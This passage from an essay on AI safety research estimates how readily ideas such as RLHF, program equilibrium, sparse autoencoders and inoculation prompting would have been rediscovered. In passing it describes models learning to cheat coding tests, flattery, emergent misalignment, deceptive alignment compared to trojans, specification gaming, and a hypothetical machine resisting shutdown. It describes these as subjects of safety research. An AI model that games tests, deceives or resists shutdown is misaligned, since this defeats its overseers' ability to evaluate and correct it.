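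DeepMind's Sparrow, a chatbot trained with human feedback and announced in September 2022, is the obvious candidate for an independent rediscovery of RLHF, but it was not independent of OpenAI's work. DeepMind researchers had co-written the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences, and Geoffrey Irving, who started OpenAI's larger project to apply RLHF to language models, had since moved to DeepMind.

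A few weeks later Habryka thought he had found a natural experiment. Microsoft released a Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, that behaved so badly he called it economically unviable. An outside observer had guessed that Microsoft trained it without RLHF. If so, the next best method was much worse. Others replied that Microsoft had trained it poorly, since Sydney repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not. The comparison can't separate the effect of the method from how well Microsoft used it.

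Habryka and Christiano disagreed less about the numbers than it seemed from their argument. Habryka thought ChatGPT had added about $10 billion to investment in AI and that RLHF accounted for at least half of its impact. Christiano accepted that $10 billion was plausible once Habryka explained that he meant 2–5% of a very broad total. Christiano estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks, while Habryka estimated eight to sixteen. Both estimates are for the whole product, including its convenient interface, and rest on little more than intuition.

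A commenter on Christiano's post argued that if others would have done RLHF anyway, his work on it had made no difference. Christiano answered that doing something sooner and in a different way matters a lot, and that most contributions to science and engineering have this kind of effect. But he conceded that safety researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and worked on something else meanwhile, because most of the research he had hoped it would make possible didn't work well on models the size of GPT-3.

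Others had published the general method by 2012, so it did not depend on Christiano. Companies would probably have scaled it up once they wanted to sell chatbots, but nobody outside his group of colleagues did so early enough to show how long it would have taken without him.

### Program equilibrium

The history of program equilibrium is almost the reverse, because people kept finding the same thing without building on each other's work. Program equilibrium concerns the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In one version, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Each player scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does, so two rational players end up with 1 point each.

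Now suppose that each player submits a computer program to play on their behalf, and that each program can read the other's code. A player can submit this program:

```
if the other program is identical to this one:
    cooperate
else:
    defect
```

If both players submit it, both get 3. A player who switches to any other program faces defection and gets at most 1. Neither has a reason to switch, so the pair of programs is a program equilibrium.

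The economist Preston McAfee described this program in an unpublished working paper in 1984. J. V. Howard published it in the journal *Theory and Decision* in 1988, and Ariel Rubinstein included it in a 1998 book on bounded rationality. Tennenholtz presented it again in *Program Equilibrium* (2004), to computer scientists and game theorists interested in software agents on the internet. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) confirms that all four works describe the same program, so the match is unusually exact.

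Whether these discoveries were independent is harder to judge. It is unclear whether Howard knew of McAfee's working paper, but few people outside McAfee's field would have come across it. Tennenholtz derived the program from John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. He mentioned Howard only in passing, with a footnote to an encyclopedia article, and did not discuss McAfee. Someone who had started from Howard's paper would more likely have cited it directly. Tennenholtz probably found the program himself and learned of Howard's work later, although the encyclopedia article could have given him the idea.

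Unlike the others, he also defined program equilibrium for games in general and proved that it can support any outcome the players' strategies can produce, provided each player gets at least as much as they could guarantee themselves against hostile opponents. The proof uses a longer version of the same program, which punishes anyone who submits something different. Economists already had similar "folk theorems" for repeated games, but his applies to a game played once.

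#### The provability version

*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that two copies of the original program will defect against each other if someone adds a harmless comment to one of them. Nakayama had tried to fix this problem in December 1999 in *Kinship-Recognition and Self-Sacrifice in Prisoners' Dilemma*. Working from Howard's and Rubinstein's versions, he proved that a program can recognize a family of similar programs as well as exact copies of itself.

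Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, found a more flexible solution. Their program FairBot looks for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and cooperates only if it finds one. One might expect two FairBots to wait for each other forever, or to defect. To see why they cooperate, let $P$ be the statement that FairBot cooperates with FairBot, and let $\Box P$ mean that $P$ has a proof. FairBot's code guarantees that if $P$ has a proof, then FairBot cooperates, which makes $P$ true. It is therefore possible to prove

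$$\Box P\rightarrow P$$

Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, implies that whenever a statement of this form is provable in ordinary arithmetic, so is $P$. So both FairBots find the proof and cooperate. They don't need identical code, because the proof concerns what the programs do, not how they are written. Vladimir Slepnev first proved this in an unpublished draft, which Barasz and colleagues credit.

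Barasz and colleagues cite McAfee, Howard and Tennenholtz, so their use of the original program counts as transmission. The new part of their paper came from philosophical work on how agents should decide when others can predict them. They do not cite Nakayama, and seem to have noticed the weakness and looked for a remedy without knowing that he had done both fourteen years earlier.

#### Why people kept rediscovering it

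Three or four discoveries in twenty years show that the program was not very hard to find. The long gaps between them are even stronger evidence that the idea spread slowly. A researcher who has read about an idea can't rediscover it, so each new discovery is a sign that the earlier ones had not reached the people who could use them. McAfee's paper was unpublished, Howard wrote for decision theorists, and hardly anyone in the 1980s had programs that needed to negotiate with each other.

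Tennenholtz published at a better time and gave the idea a name that others adopted. Barasz and colleagues list several papers that extended his theory within a few years, with new folk theorems and a version that holds up against groups of defectors. Later authors disagree about whom to credit. In *Program equilibrium*, van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011) credit Howard with the concept and Tennenholtz with formalizing it further, while *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) states that Tennenholtz introduced the setting. A reader who relied on the 2026 paper would wrongly conclude that the idea had been discovered only once.

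The idea has since become useful in practice for AI agents, because their developers may let other agents inspect their code. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) gives this as one reason traditional game theory may be less relevant to AI agents. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses FairBot as an example for agents that adapt to each other's strategies. The current work would probably look much the same if McAfee had never written his paper, but it might well have started later without Tennenholtz, even though he was the fourth to describe the program.

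### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers who study the inside of a neural network would like each neuron to represent one thing, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things. One explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts, or features, than it has neurons by storing each as a pattern spread over many neurons. The patterns overlap, but this does little harm if only a few features are active at once.

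A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the features. It takes the activity $x$ of a layer and describes it as a combination of patterns from a much longer list, with strengths $f_1, f_2, \dots$. It then uses these strengths to produce a reconstruction $\hat{x}$ of the original activity. Training minimizes

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i |f_i|$$

The first term penalizes reconstruction errors. The second penalizes using many patterns at once, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty. Researchers then try to interpret each pattern by looking at the text that activates it.

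In March 2021, Zeyu Yun, Yubei Chen, Bruno Olshausen and Yann LeCun applied sparse coding, a method closely related to sparse autoencoders, to the language model BERT. They found patterns that corresponded to word meanings, grammatical structures and longer-range features of a text. The two methods have the same aim, but sparse coding solves a separate optimization problem to find the feature strengths for each input, whereas a sparse autoencoder learns to calculate them in one step. For someone who wants to know which features a model has, the methods differ mainly in how much computation they need. Olshausen had helped to invent sparse coding in the 1990s to explain how the brain processes images.

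Safety researchers came to the method another way, through work on superposition. In September 2022, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere published "Toy Models of Superposition", which demonstrated the effect in small networks and suggested sparse coding as a possible way to undo it. That December, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge reported promising results with sparse autoencoders on artificial data. In a September 2023 paper, Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues, including Sharkey, applied sparse autoencoders to small language models. About three weeks later, Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic published "Towards Monosemanticity", which broke down a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features.

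Either of the 2023 teams could have replaced the other with very little delay. But both drew on "Toy Models of Superposition", and the Anthropic team could also have read Sharkey's report nine months before publishing its own work. The near-tie is therefore weak evidence about how soon anyone would have tried sparse autoencoders without the 2022 work. Yun's paper is better evidence because it came out 18 months before "Toy Models of Superposition". It shows that someone outside AI safety could decompose a language model in this way, though it did not prompt nearly as much research as followed in 2023.

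### Casper's charge of reinvention

Stephen Casper, then a doctoral student at MIT, argued in February 2023 that this kind of thing happened too often. In a series of posts called "The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence", he wrote that interpretability researchers in the AI safety community were isolated from the wider field and had reinvented or renamed several of its ideas. His examples included:

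- Superposition, and neurons that respond to several things, which he compared to the older study of entangled representations.
- Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what algorithm a network has learned. Casper saw it as closely related to program synthesis, in which computers construct programs that match given behaviour.
- Deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well until it has a chance to do otherwise. He pointed out that it resembles a trojan, a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model and a trigger sets off.

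The comparison between superposition and entanglement is only partly right. A representation is entangled when each neuron mixes several factors. If there are no more factors than neurons, choosing better axes can in principle separate them. Superposition involves more features than neurons, so no choice of axes can separate them all, and researchers need a list with more patterns than there are neurons. "Toy Models of Superposition" also discusses disentanglement in its account of related work.

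Trojan detection has more practical overlap with AI safety work than program synthesis does. A test that finds planted triggers might also catch a deceptive model, even though an attacker plants a trojan and training could produce deception by accident. Program synthesis shares a goal with mechanistic interpretability, but an engineer could not simply use one field's tools in the other.

Casper's distinction between reinventing and renaming also matters for replaceability. Researchers who reinvent an idea without knowing the older work reach it independently, while those who rename it have taken it from that work. Either way, the safety researchers were not essential to the idea, though they may have been essential to its uptake among people worried about AI.

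### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting is the most recent of the four methods, and its discoverers documented their overlap best. If a company trains a model on solutions to programming problems, and many of the solutions cheat by returning exactly the values that the tests check for, the model will learn to cheat. With inoculation prompting, the company adds an instruction to cheat to the training examples, such as a request for code that works only on the given test. After training, the company leaves the instruction out, and the model cheats much less than it otherwise would.

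Two teams published this method in October 2025. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) used it on fairly small open models to reduce cheating in code, flattery, toxic replies and reliance on misleading cues, and checked that the models still learned the intended skills. They also found that instructions that drew out more of the bad behaviour before training generally gave better protection afterwards (correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four settings), which provides a way to choose among instructions.

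In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) worked mainly with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. In one experiment they trained it on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, with an added instruction that it always speaks Spanish. When they removed the instruction after training, the model answered in English but often still used capitals. They also studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, starts to behave badly in general. Telling the model during training that it was "a malicious, evil assistant" largely prevented this.

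Statements from both groups suggest that they developed the method independently. Wichers and colleagues write in their acknowledgements that they discovered they were testing the same idea as Tan's team, and that Daniel Tan then suggested the name. They repeat in a post for Anthropic that Tan's team studied the method concurrently and named it. According to the joint announcement, *Inoculation prompting*, the groups learned of each other too late for a merger to make sense, so they agreed on a name and coordinated the release.

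The two groups started from different theories, which makes this account more credible. A researcher on Wichers's project said in the comments that its original theory was about obedience: if the instructions ask for whatever the training rewards, the model never has to learn to disobey. Tan and colleagues instead argue that the instructions make the training examples less surprising, so a model already likely to respond in Spanish doesn't have to change much to fit Spanish examples. The researcher on Wichers's project later came to doubt the obedience theory and to favour one closer to Tan's.

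However, both teams knew the February 2025 paper that introduced emergent misalignment. Tan co-wrote it, and both teams cite it. It reported that a model trained on insecure code did not become broadly misaligned if the requests said the code was for teaching. This was already an instance of inoculation, though the paper did not present it as a general method. Tan's team also thanks Samuel Marks, who co-wrote the other team's paper, for feedback, but does not say when he gave it.

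In a third paper from the same month, Ariana Azarbal and colleagues applied the idea to reinforcement learning. It hardly counts as another independent discovery, because Azarbal and Nevan Wichers both worked on this paper and on Wichers's.

Because the groups coordinated their release, the publication dates can't show who was first or by how much. They do suggest that if one of the teams had not done the work, the field would have been delayed by a few months at most. Having both was still useful because their results differed on one point. Tan's team found that a general instruction worked badly when it described only half of the training examples, while Wichers's team got good results with a half-and-half mixture of cheating and honest code. *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* later replicated and extended seven of the two teams' experiments to check whether part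 of the effect comes simply from training with one prompt and testing with another.

### The four methods compared

| Method | Lag | Shared source | What differed | Main link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference learning | 6 years, 2011 to 2017 | Akrour's and Wilson's papers | Deep networks, short clips and real human feedback at scale | Transmission |
| Program equilibrium | 4 years, then 16, then 10 | Theory of computation | Same program until 2004; general theorem in 2004; proofs replace exact matching in 2014 | Probably independent up to 2004, then transmission |
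| Sparse autoencoders | 2.5 years from Yun, then about 3 weeks | Sparse coding; the 2022 superposition paper for the 2023 teams | Method of finding the strengths; models studied | Common source |
| Inoculation prompting | Unknown, because of the joint release | Work on emergent misalignment | Models, placement of the instruction and original theory | Independent, with a common source |

The lags were shortest soon after someone had drawn attention to a problem. Sharkey's team tried sparse autoencoders within three months of the superposition paper, and both teams published inoculation prompting within eight months of the emergent misalignment paper. Once many capable people are looking at the same problem, any one of those who solve it is easy to replace, perhaps much easier than the person who drew their attention to it.

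## Estimating how long an idea would have been delayed

Omohundro published his argument six years after Yudkowsky stated the general claim, and two teams published inoculation prompting in the same month. Such gaps directly measure the delay only if the later finder was independent, and their length depends partly on luck. To estimate the delay more reliably, an analyst has to estimate how often new finders appear.

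### From an arrival rate to a delay

The arrival rate, written $\lambda$, is the chance per year that someone new independently reaches the idea. (Strictly, it is the average number of new arrivals per year, which comes to nearly the same thing when the rate is low.) Suppose that $\lambda$ stays constant and that one person's progress doesn't affect another's. Divide $t$ years into $n$ short periods. The chance that nobody arrives in any one period is about $1-\lambda t/n$, so the chance that nobody arrives in all $n$ of them is this number multiplied by itself $n$ times. As the periods get shorter, the result approaches a simple formula:

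$$P(\text{no other arrival in } t \text{ years})=\left(1-\frac{\lambda t}{n}\right)^n\rightarrow e^{-\lambda t}$$

The mean wait for the next finder is $1/\lambda$ years. The median is shorter, at about $0.69/\lambda$, because a few ideas take a very long time to reappear and raise the mean. At a rate of 3% a year, the mean is 33 years and the median 23, and there is a 55% chance that nobody else will have found the idea after 20 years.

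This approach comes from the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton, who argued in the late 1970s that chance could explain the pattern of multiples. A constant arrival rate leads to the Poisson distribution that Li and colleagues tested. With an average of one finder per discovery, about 37% of the available discoveries have no finder, 37% have one, and 26% have two or more. The historian Derek de Solla Price had found in 1963 that an average of one roughly fitted Merton's 264 multiples. But a list of multiples leaves out discoveries with only one finder, and discoveries that were never made can't be listed at all. Price and Simonton had to infer the number of each from the multiples alone, so their work is a better guide to the form of the model than to the value of $\lambda$.

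### Measured rates of independent discovery

A realistic value for $\lambda$ has to come from a field where someone has counted discoveries in general, not just multiples. In 1966 the sociologist Warren Hagstrom tried to do this by asking American mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists whether anyone had beaten them to a discovery. More than 60% said this had happened to them at least once, he reported in *Competition in Science* (1974).

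That figure covers whole careers. The economist Matt Clancy, who writes New Things Under the Sun, takes a more useful one from the same survey. Of 1,947 scientists, 1.2% said that someone had beaten them to the result they were currently working on. If they were halfway through their projects on average, and the risk of being beaten was constant over a project, about 2.5% of projects would be beaten to their result before they finished.

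The two figures are hard to reconcile. At 2.5% per project, a scientist would need about 40 projects to have a 63% chance of losing at least once, the share Clancy gives. That seems too many for a typical respondent. Perhaps the true rate was higher, or the scientists used a looser standard when looking back over their careers.

Scientists have also become more secretive since 1966, according to *For Money or Glory?* (Hong and Walsh, 2008), which compared surveys taken about 30 years apart. In 1998 only 13% of experimental biologists felt safe discussing their current research with everyone doing similar work. Secrecy was most closely related to the fear that a rival would publish first, but it probably also causes duplication, because people who don't know about a rival's project have no reason to drop their own. A rate from a secretive field may therefore be a poor guide to a more open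 one.

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, used dated deposits in structural biology's databank rather than relying on memory. They treated two proteins as the same if their amino-acid sequences were at least 50% similar. They counted a team as scooped if a rival's model became public after the team had deposited its own model but before that model was released. Between 1999 and 2017, 2.9% of projects were scooped, and just under 5% either won or lost such a race.

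The 2.9% covers only the time a model stays confidential, usually two to six months, because a rival's model had to come out in that time to count. If rival models come out at a steady rate, 2.9% in six months is about 6% a year, and 2.9% in two months is about 18%. The count is slightly low because Hill and Stein left out races in which the two models came out less than two weeks apart. But the rate may not be steady. If a new technique prompts several teams to start on a protein at once, they will tend to finish close together, and a rate measured over a few months will be too high for the following years.

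Hill and Stein also surveyed 822 structural biologists. On average, respondents estimated a 27% chance of losing such a race for a very promising project, but the rate for the most comparable projects in the data was 8%. The respondents may have been counting looser kinds of overlap. Even so, an originator's belief that someone else was close behind is weak evidence that someone was.

For new technical words in evolutionary medicine, which applies evolutionary biology to health, Clancy thinks the true rate is nearer 2–3% than the raw figure of 5.6%. Even that may be too high. In *Quantifying simultaneous innovations in evolutionary medicine*, Painter, van der Wouden and colleagues (2020) examined five words that stayed in use every year after they were introduced. They counted 19 independent introductions among 22 papers, treating papers as independent if they shared no authors and did not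 cite each other. But the papers that introduced "triglyceride" in 2009 included one on lung development in rats and one on metabolic syndrome in Samoans, and neither could have replaced the other.

The rate for patents is far lower. Clancy calculates 0.02% by dividing the US patent office's 1,329 decisions by roughly 6.3 million successful applications. But Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds (2020), in *The Paper Trail of Knowledge Spillovers*, note that the office considered two pending applications only if inventors had filed them within three months of each other. Multiplying by four to cover a full year still gives less than 0.1%. The figure also leaves out duplicates that examiners missed.

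Some of these inventions were less independent than the legal label suggests. Ganguli and colleagues found that rival inventors were 1.4 to 4 times as likely as comparable pairs of inventors to live in the same area. In one case, a team at the drug company Allergan and an inventor named Larry Blake both found that an electrical discharge strengthened the bond between an artificial eye lens and the struts that hold it in place. The patent office dated the Allergan team's idea to 1985 and Blake's to August 1987. Between those dates, Blake consulted for Allergan on a different project, and employees testified that its research department had no secrets. He may have picked up the idea there rather than arriving at it independently.

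| What the researchers counted | Share with a rival | Time in which the rival had to appear | Rough yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists' projects, 1966 | About 2.5% | One project, perhaps one or two years | 1–3% |
| Protein models, 1999–2017 | 2.9% | Two to six months | 6–18% |
| New words in evolutionary medicine, 2007–2011 | 5.6% | The same calendar year | Below 5.6% |
| US patents, 1998–2014 | 0.02% | About three months | Below 0.1% |

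### How many ideas would still be missing after 20 years

Clancy uses a 2–3% annual chance that someone else publishes an idea to estimate what would happen if the person working on it dropped it. The chance that nobody else has published it after 20 years is then between $0.97^{20}$ and $0.98^{20}$, or 54–67%. This assumes that a project takes one year. If it takes two, the 2–3% applies to each two-year period, and the chance rises to 74–82%. At 10% a year, the chance of nobody else publishing within 20 years is 12%.

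Adjusting for time makes a large difference. If protein models typically stayed confidential for four months, the 2.9% in structural biology would correspond to about 9% a year, and only 17% of the models would still be missing after 20 years. But structural biology is unusually favourable to rediscovery, because researchers can look up which proteins nobody has solved, and each has one right answer. AI safety researchers in 2001 had no similar list of unsolved problems that included instrumental convergence.

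Clancy also points out that a rate measured from near-simultaneous discoveries might not hold for later years. New knowledge could make a missed idea easier to find, or researchers could move on to other topics and become less likely to find it. Checking which happens is hard because most people who could rediscover an idea hear about it first.

Patents provide a rough check. Examiners later used about 14% of a large sample of US patents from 1999 to 2007 as grounds to reject someone else's application, at least initially, because the invention wasn't new. Many of these applications only partly overlapped with the earlier patent. Allowing for this, Clancy estimates that inventors reinvented at most about 8% of patents over a decade, or 0.8% a year. He puts little weight on the figure, which leaves out inventors who searched the records and gave up but may include some who had copied.

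Wars and political divisions provide another check because they can keep researchers from hearing about each other's work. During the First World War, scientific journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and scientists cited the other side's work 85% less. The titles of papers from the two sides grew steadily less alike, which suggests that scientists were moving on to different subjects instead of making the same discoveries twice. During the Cold War, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis spent 20 years on a problem that nobody he asked in America could help with. When contact with Soviet mathematicians became easier, he learned that they had done a lot of work on such problems.

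These examples show that an idea can be within reach for decades without anyone on one side finding it, but not how often this happens, since people tend to remember the most striking cases. When the Soviet Union collapsed, the number of papers by American mathematicians and the citations to them did not change much, possibly because each side had already found, or heard about, the other's most important results.

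### Ideas whose value people can see in advance

An average rate can mislead because researchers don't choose projects at random. Many will work on a problem if they expect the answer to matter. The cleanest evidence again comes from structural biology, where Hill and Stein, in related work, predicted how many citations a protein model would receive. They used only information available before the work began, such as how many papers already discussed the protein and whether it occurs in humans. More teams worked on the proteins with higher predicted citations. The most popular group of similar proteins had almost 50 times as many models as the median group.

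Other evidence supports the same conclusion but is harder to interpret. Hill and Stein found that papers on models in a race received about 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for papers on other models. Hagstrom found that highly cited scientists had more often been beaten by rivals. More valuable patents are also more likely to block a later application. But citations and patent values become known only afterwards, so these results can't separate ideas that looked promising from those that turned out well.

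Clancy suggests that the rate for the most promising ideas might be 10% a year instead of 2–3%. He concludes that for most of the important ideas, someone else might make the discovery if the first person didn't. The exceptions are ideas whose importance becomes clear only in retrospect. If the only person working on such an idea gives up, it may be a very long time before anyone else tries.

AI safety has ideas of both kinds. Human feedback became obviously valuable once companies wanted to sell chatbots, and programmers whose programs cheated had a practical reason to find out why. But in 2001, instrumental convergence would have seemed important only to the few people who already took superintelligent machines seriously. This is a reason to use a rate nearer 3% than 10%, although the idea's simplicity and its many precedents in fiction and philosophy are reasons to use a higher one.

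### Updating on a single rediscovery

It is better to start with a range of possible rates than with one, because nobody knows the rate for a particular idea. A gamma distribution is a convenient way to describe the range. It has two settings, a shape $a$ and a rate $b$, and gives each possible value of $\lambda$ a weight proportional to

$$\lambda^{a-1}e^{-b\lambda}$$

The average value of $\lambda$ is $a/b$. With $a=1$ and $b=33$, for example, the average is about 3% a year, but much lower and much higher rates are possible. If rates vary between ideas in this way, a few ideas will have far more finders than a Poisson distribution with a single rate predicts, which is the pattern Li and colleagues found.

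The distribution is also easy to update. Suppose that $k$ further people arrive independently in the $T$ years after the original discovery. The new shape is $A=a+k$ and the new rate is $B=b+T$. Averaging $e^{-\lambda t}$ over the updated range gives the chance that nobody new arrives in the next $t$ years:

$$P(\text{no arrival in } t \text{ years})=\left(\frac{B}{B+t}\right)^A$$

Setting this to one half gives the median wait:

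$$t_{\text{median}}=B\left(2^{1/A}-1\right)$$

If one other person reached an idea after four years and $a=1$, then $b=33$ gives $A=2$ and $B=37$, so the median wait is $37\times 0.414$, or about 15 years. With $b=10$, which means an average rate of 10%, $B$ is 14 and the median wait is about 6 years.

| Average rate assumed at first | Median wait before counting the rediscovery | Median wait after counting it |
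|---|---|---|
| 3% a year ($b=33$) | 33 years | 15 years |
| 10% a year ($b=10$) | 10 years | 6 years |

The first estimate is 33 years, longer than the 23 years that a fixed rate of 3% implies, because the true rate could be much lower than that average. One rediscovery cuts the estimated wait by about half. The choice of starting range matters more, because even after the update one range gives a wait more than two and a half times as long as the other. The exact date of the rediscovery has little effect. If the second person had found the idea after one year instead of four, the estimate would fall only from 15 years to 14.

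If a second person found the idea four years later, was certainly independent, and would have finished at the same time anyway, then the originator brought the idea forward by exactly four years, and no formula is needed. The median wait of 15 years is an estimate of how long the next arrival would probably take if the second person had been missing too. This estimate matters when the second person might not have been independent, or when the analyst wants to know how much the originator's contribution depended on someone else's good luck.

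### When the field is growing

A constant rate is unrealistic for a field that is gaining researchers. Suppose instead that the rate starts at $\lambda_0$ and grows continuously at a yearly rate $g$, so that it is $\lambda_0e^{gt}$ after $t$ years. Adding up the rate over that time gives the expected number of arrivals:

$$\lambda_0\,\frac{e^{gt}-1}{g}$$

The chance of no arrival falls to one half when this number reaches $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. The median wait is therefore

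$$t_{\text{median}}=\frac{1}{g}\ln\left(1+\frac{g\ln 2}{\lambda_0}\right)$$

If the rate of rediscovery starts at 3% and grows by 20% a year, the median wait is about 9 years, compared with 23 years at a constant 3%. By the ninth year, the rate has risen to about 17%. Growth therefore matters about as much as the starting rate. An idea that appeared shortly before a boom may have been only a few years early, even if hardly anyone was working on it.

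This calculation can understate an originator's effect, because the originator may have caused some of the field's growth. People who read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and went into AI safety could then find other ideas. If the field would have grown by only 10% a year without the originator, the median wait for the idea would be 12 years instead of 9.

Growth also changes how much evidence a period without a rediscovery provides. In a field that grows by 10% a year, six years contain as much work as about 8.2 years at the starting size. The next two estimates use these "effective years" in place of $T$ and $t$ in the gamma formulas, then convert the answer back into calendar years.

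### An estimate for the general claim of instrumental convergence

An estimate of how long the general claim would have taken to appear without Yudkowsky needs several assumptions:

- The claim has to be about machines. This excludes Hobbes and Rawls, as well as the work on empowerment, which covers only a related premise.
- Yudkowsky was first, in 2001. Omohundro followed in 2007, and there is a 30–70% chance that he reached the claim independently and would have done so by then anyway.
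- Nobody else reached it independently between those dates, though few of the people who might have done so had read Yudkowsky.
- The average rate in 2001 was between 3% and 10% a year, with $a=1$.
- The number of potential finders grew by 10% a year, with or without Yudkowsky.

If Omohundro was independent, the delay would have been six years. When the chance of this is 50% or more, six years is also the median estimate, whatever the arrival rate. The rate matters only if Omohundro was probably not independent. Suppose that the chance is 30%. The remaining 70% covers the case in which nobody else arrived in 8.2 effective years, so $A=1$ and $B=b+8.2$. Let $x$ be the number of effective years after 2007. The chance that someone has found the idea reaches one half when

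$$0.3+0.7\left(1-\frac{B}{B+x}\right)=0.5$$

which gives $x=0.4B$. With $b=33$, this is 16.5 effective years, a point the growing field reaches about 12 years after 2001. With $b=10$, it gets there after about 9 years.

The median delay is therefore between 6 and 12 years, so the claim would probably have appeared between 2007 and 2013. The upper figure depends heavily on the growth assumption. If the field had not grown, a 30% chance that Omohundro was independent would give a median delay of 12 to 22 years.

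The gap before 2001 is also evidence. In 1970, Good described a machine that avoids being switched off, and nobody is known to have stated the general claim about machines for the next 31 years. If the field grew by 10% a year over that period, those 31 years count as only about 9.5 effective years, because so few people worked on the subject early on. Adding these 9.5 years to $b$ raises the estimates from 9 and 12 years to 11 and 13.

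The delay could have been much longer than the median. Under the listed assumptions, there is a 7–30% chance that nobody would have stated the claim by 2021. The top of that range seems too high, given how many people began to think about AI in the 2010s. If growth is 20% a year instead of 10%, the top of the range falls to about 10%.

### An estimate for an observed case of specification gaming

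For specification gaming, the easiest level to estimate is an observed instance. The earliest of the five cases described above is Lenat's, from Eurisko. The question is how long it would have taken someone else to see such a case if Lenat hadn't. The assumptions are:

- Any program that games its objective counts, whatever the task.
- Lenat made his observation in 1983, which is approximate.
- About 19 other researchers or teams had seen a case by 2015. This comes from the original sources in Krakovna's list, which name about 20 in all.
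- Between half and all of those 19 were independent.
- The starting range for the rate is the same as before, with an average of 3–10% a year.

If the rate was constant over those 32 years, the median wait is between 1.5 and 4.4 years. The lower figure uses all 19 arrivals and a starting average of 10%, and the higher figure uses half the arrivals and a starting average of 3%.

This result doesn't fit the history. The next case on record is Sims's falling creatures, eleven years after Lenat's. Even if only half of the arrivals were independent, the average rate was about 0.3 a year, and the chance of an eleven-year gap at that rate is about 4%. A better explanation is that the rate was lower at first because few people in the 1980s had computers fast enough to search for high scores on a large scale.

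Growth of 10% a year fits better. The 32 years then contain about 235 effective years at the 1983 level, and the median wait from 1983 is between 6 and 10 years. That is consistent with Sims's discovery in 1994, which limits the delay to about eleven years if he found the idea independently. The starting range hardly matters here. If half of the arrivals were independent, raising the starting average from 3% to 10% shortens the estimate only from 10.4 years to 9.8, because nine or ten arrivals outweigh the initial guess.

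The date of the observation matters much more. By 2015 the rate in this model is almost 25 times as high as in 1983, and the median wait for another independent case is between four and nine months.

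## Correcting for gaps and biases in the historical record

All these estimates depend on knowing who reached an idea and when. Unrecorded rediscoveries make an originator look harder to replace than they were, while spurious ones have the opposite effect. An analyst can correct for some of these errors and check the result against evidence that doesn't start from a list of independent rediscoveries.

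### Why rediscoveries go missing

Once an idea is famous, hardly anyone is left who could find it independently. A programmer who realizes today that a machine with almost any goal would resist being switched off has probably come across the argument already. The lack of new independent discoveries since *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014 therefore isn't evidence that instrumental convergence was hard to find.

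To correct for this, an analyst can count only the search done by people who hadn't heard of the idea. If 90% of the potential finders knew it throughout a decade, that decade counts as about one year of independent search. The correction is much smaller for the years before Omohundro's paper. Suppose a third of the potential finders had read Yudkowsky's version between 2001 and 2007. Without Yudkowsky, those people could have found the general claim themselves, so the estimated delay falls from 12 years to about 11.

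A change in US patent rules let researchers directly measure how much disclosure reduces duplicated work. In 2000 the patent office began to disclose most applications 18 months after filing, instead of waiting until it granted the patent. New Things Under the Sun reports that Lück and colleagues compared applicants from just before and just after the change. Earlier disclosure led to 5–15% fewer later applications that infringed on pending ones, so some inventors had evidently been duplicating work they couldn't see. The effect of a famous book is probably larger, because patent records are hard to search.

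People who find an idea late also have little reason to publish it. We know that two teams discovered inoculation prompting because both were still working on it when they learned of each other. If one had published six months earlier, the other might have dropped its project, and the method would now appear to have only one discoverer. Asking people directly recovers some of these cases, as it did for the stories from digital evolution.

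Other independent discoveries remain in private records. Early subscribers to the Extropians mailing list, which began in 1991, agreed to keep their posts private. Muehlhauser wrote in *AI Risk & Opportunity* that getting everyone's permission to release them would be nearly impossible. He thought the private period lasted until 1998, but a commenter pointed out that the public archive already contained posts from 1996 and 1997. The unavailable posts therefore date from roughly 1991 to 1995, within the long gap before Yudkowsky's 2001 statement.

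Opening a private archive can raise or lower the number of independent discoverers. If a subscriber stated the general claim in 1994, Yudkowsky wasn't the first to reach it. If Yudkowsky had also heard about that post, his statement would not count as an independent discovery.

AI companies are now a larger source of private findings. The evaluation group METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post about the results. A researcher who learns something important under such terms may be unable to claim it when an outsider publishes the same thing. Companies could leave better evidence by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of each internal report. This short code, computed from the text, can later prove that the report existed on a given date without revealing its contents.

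Secrecy can also prevent a discovery from having any influence. In 1944 Alan Turing developed Delilah, a portable system for encrypting speech. The British government classified it, and it had no effect on later work.

### Why rediscoveries are overcounted

Muehlhauser hoped that his timeline would help people predict how often others independently reach conclusions about AI risk. It can't provide that rate because it omits people who thought about intelligent machines without reaching those conclusions. One commenter called the selection "cherry picked". When others asked for anyone who had criticized the ideas before 1993, the commenter replied that nobody criticizes an idea before it becomes popular. That is a fair answer, but an analyst doesn't need critics, only a count of people who had the opportunity to reach the idea and didn't.

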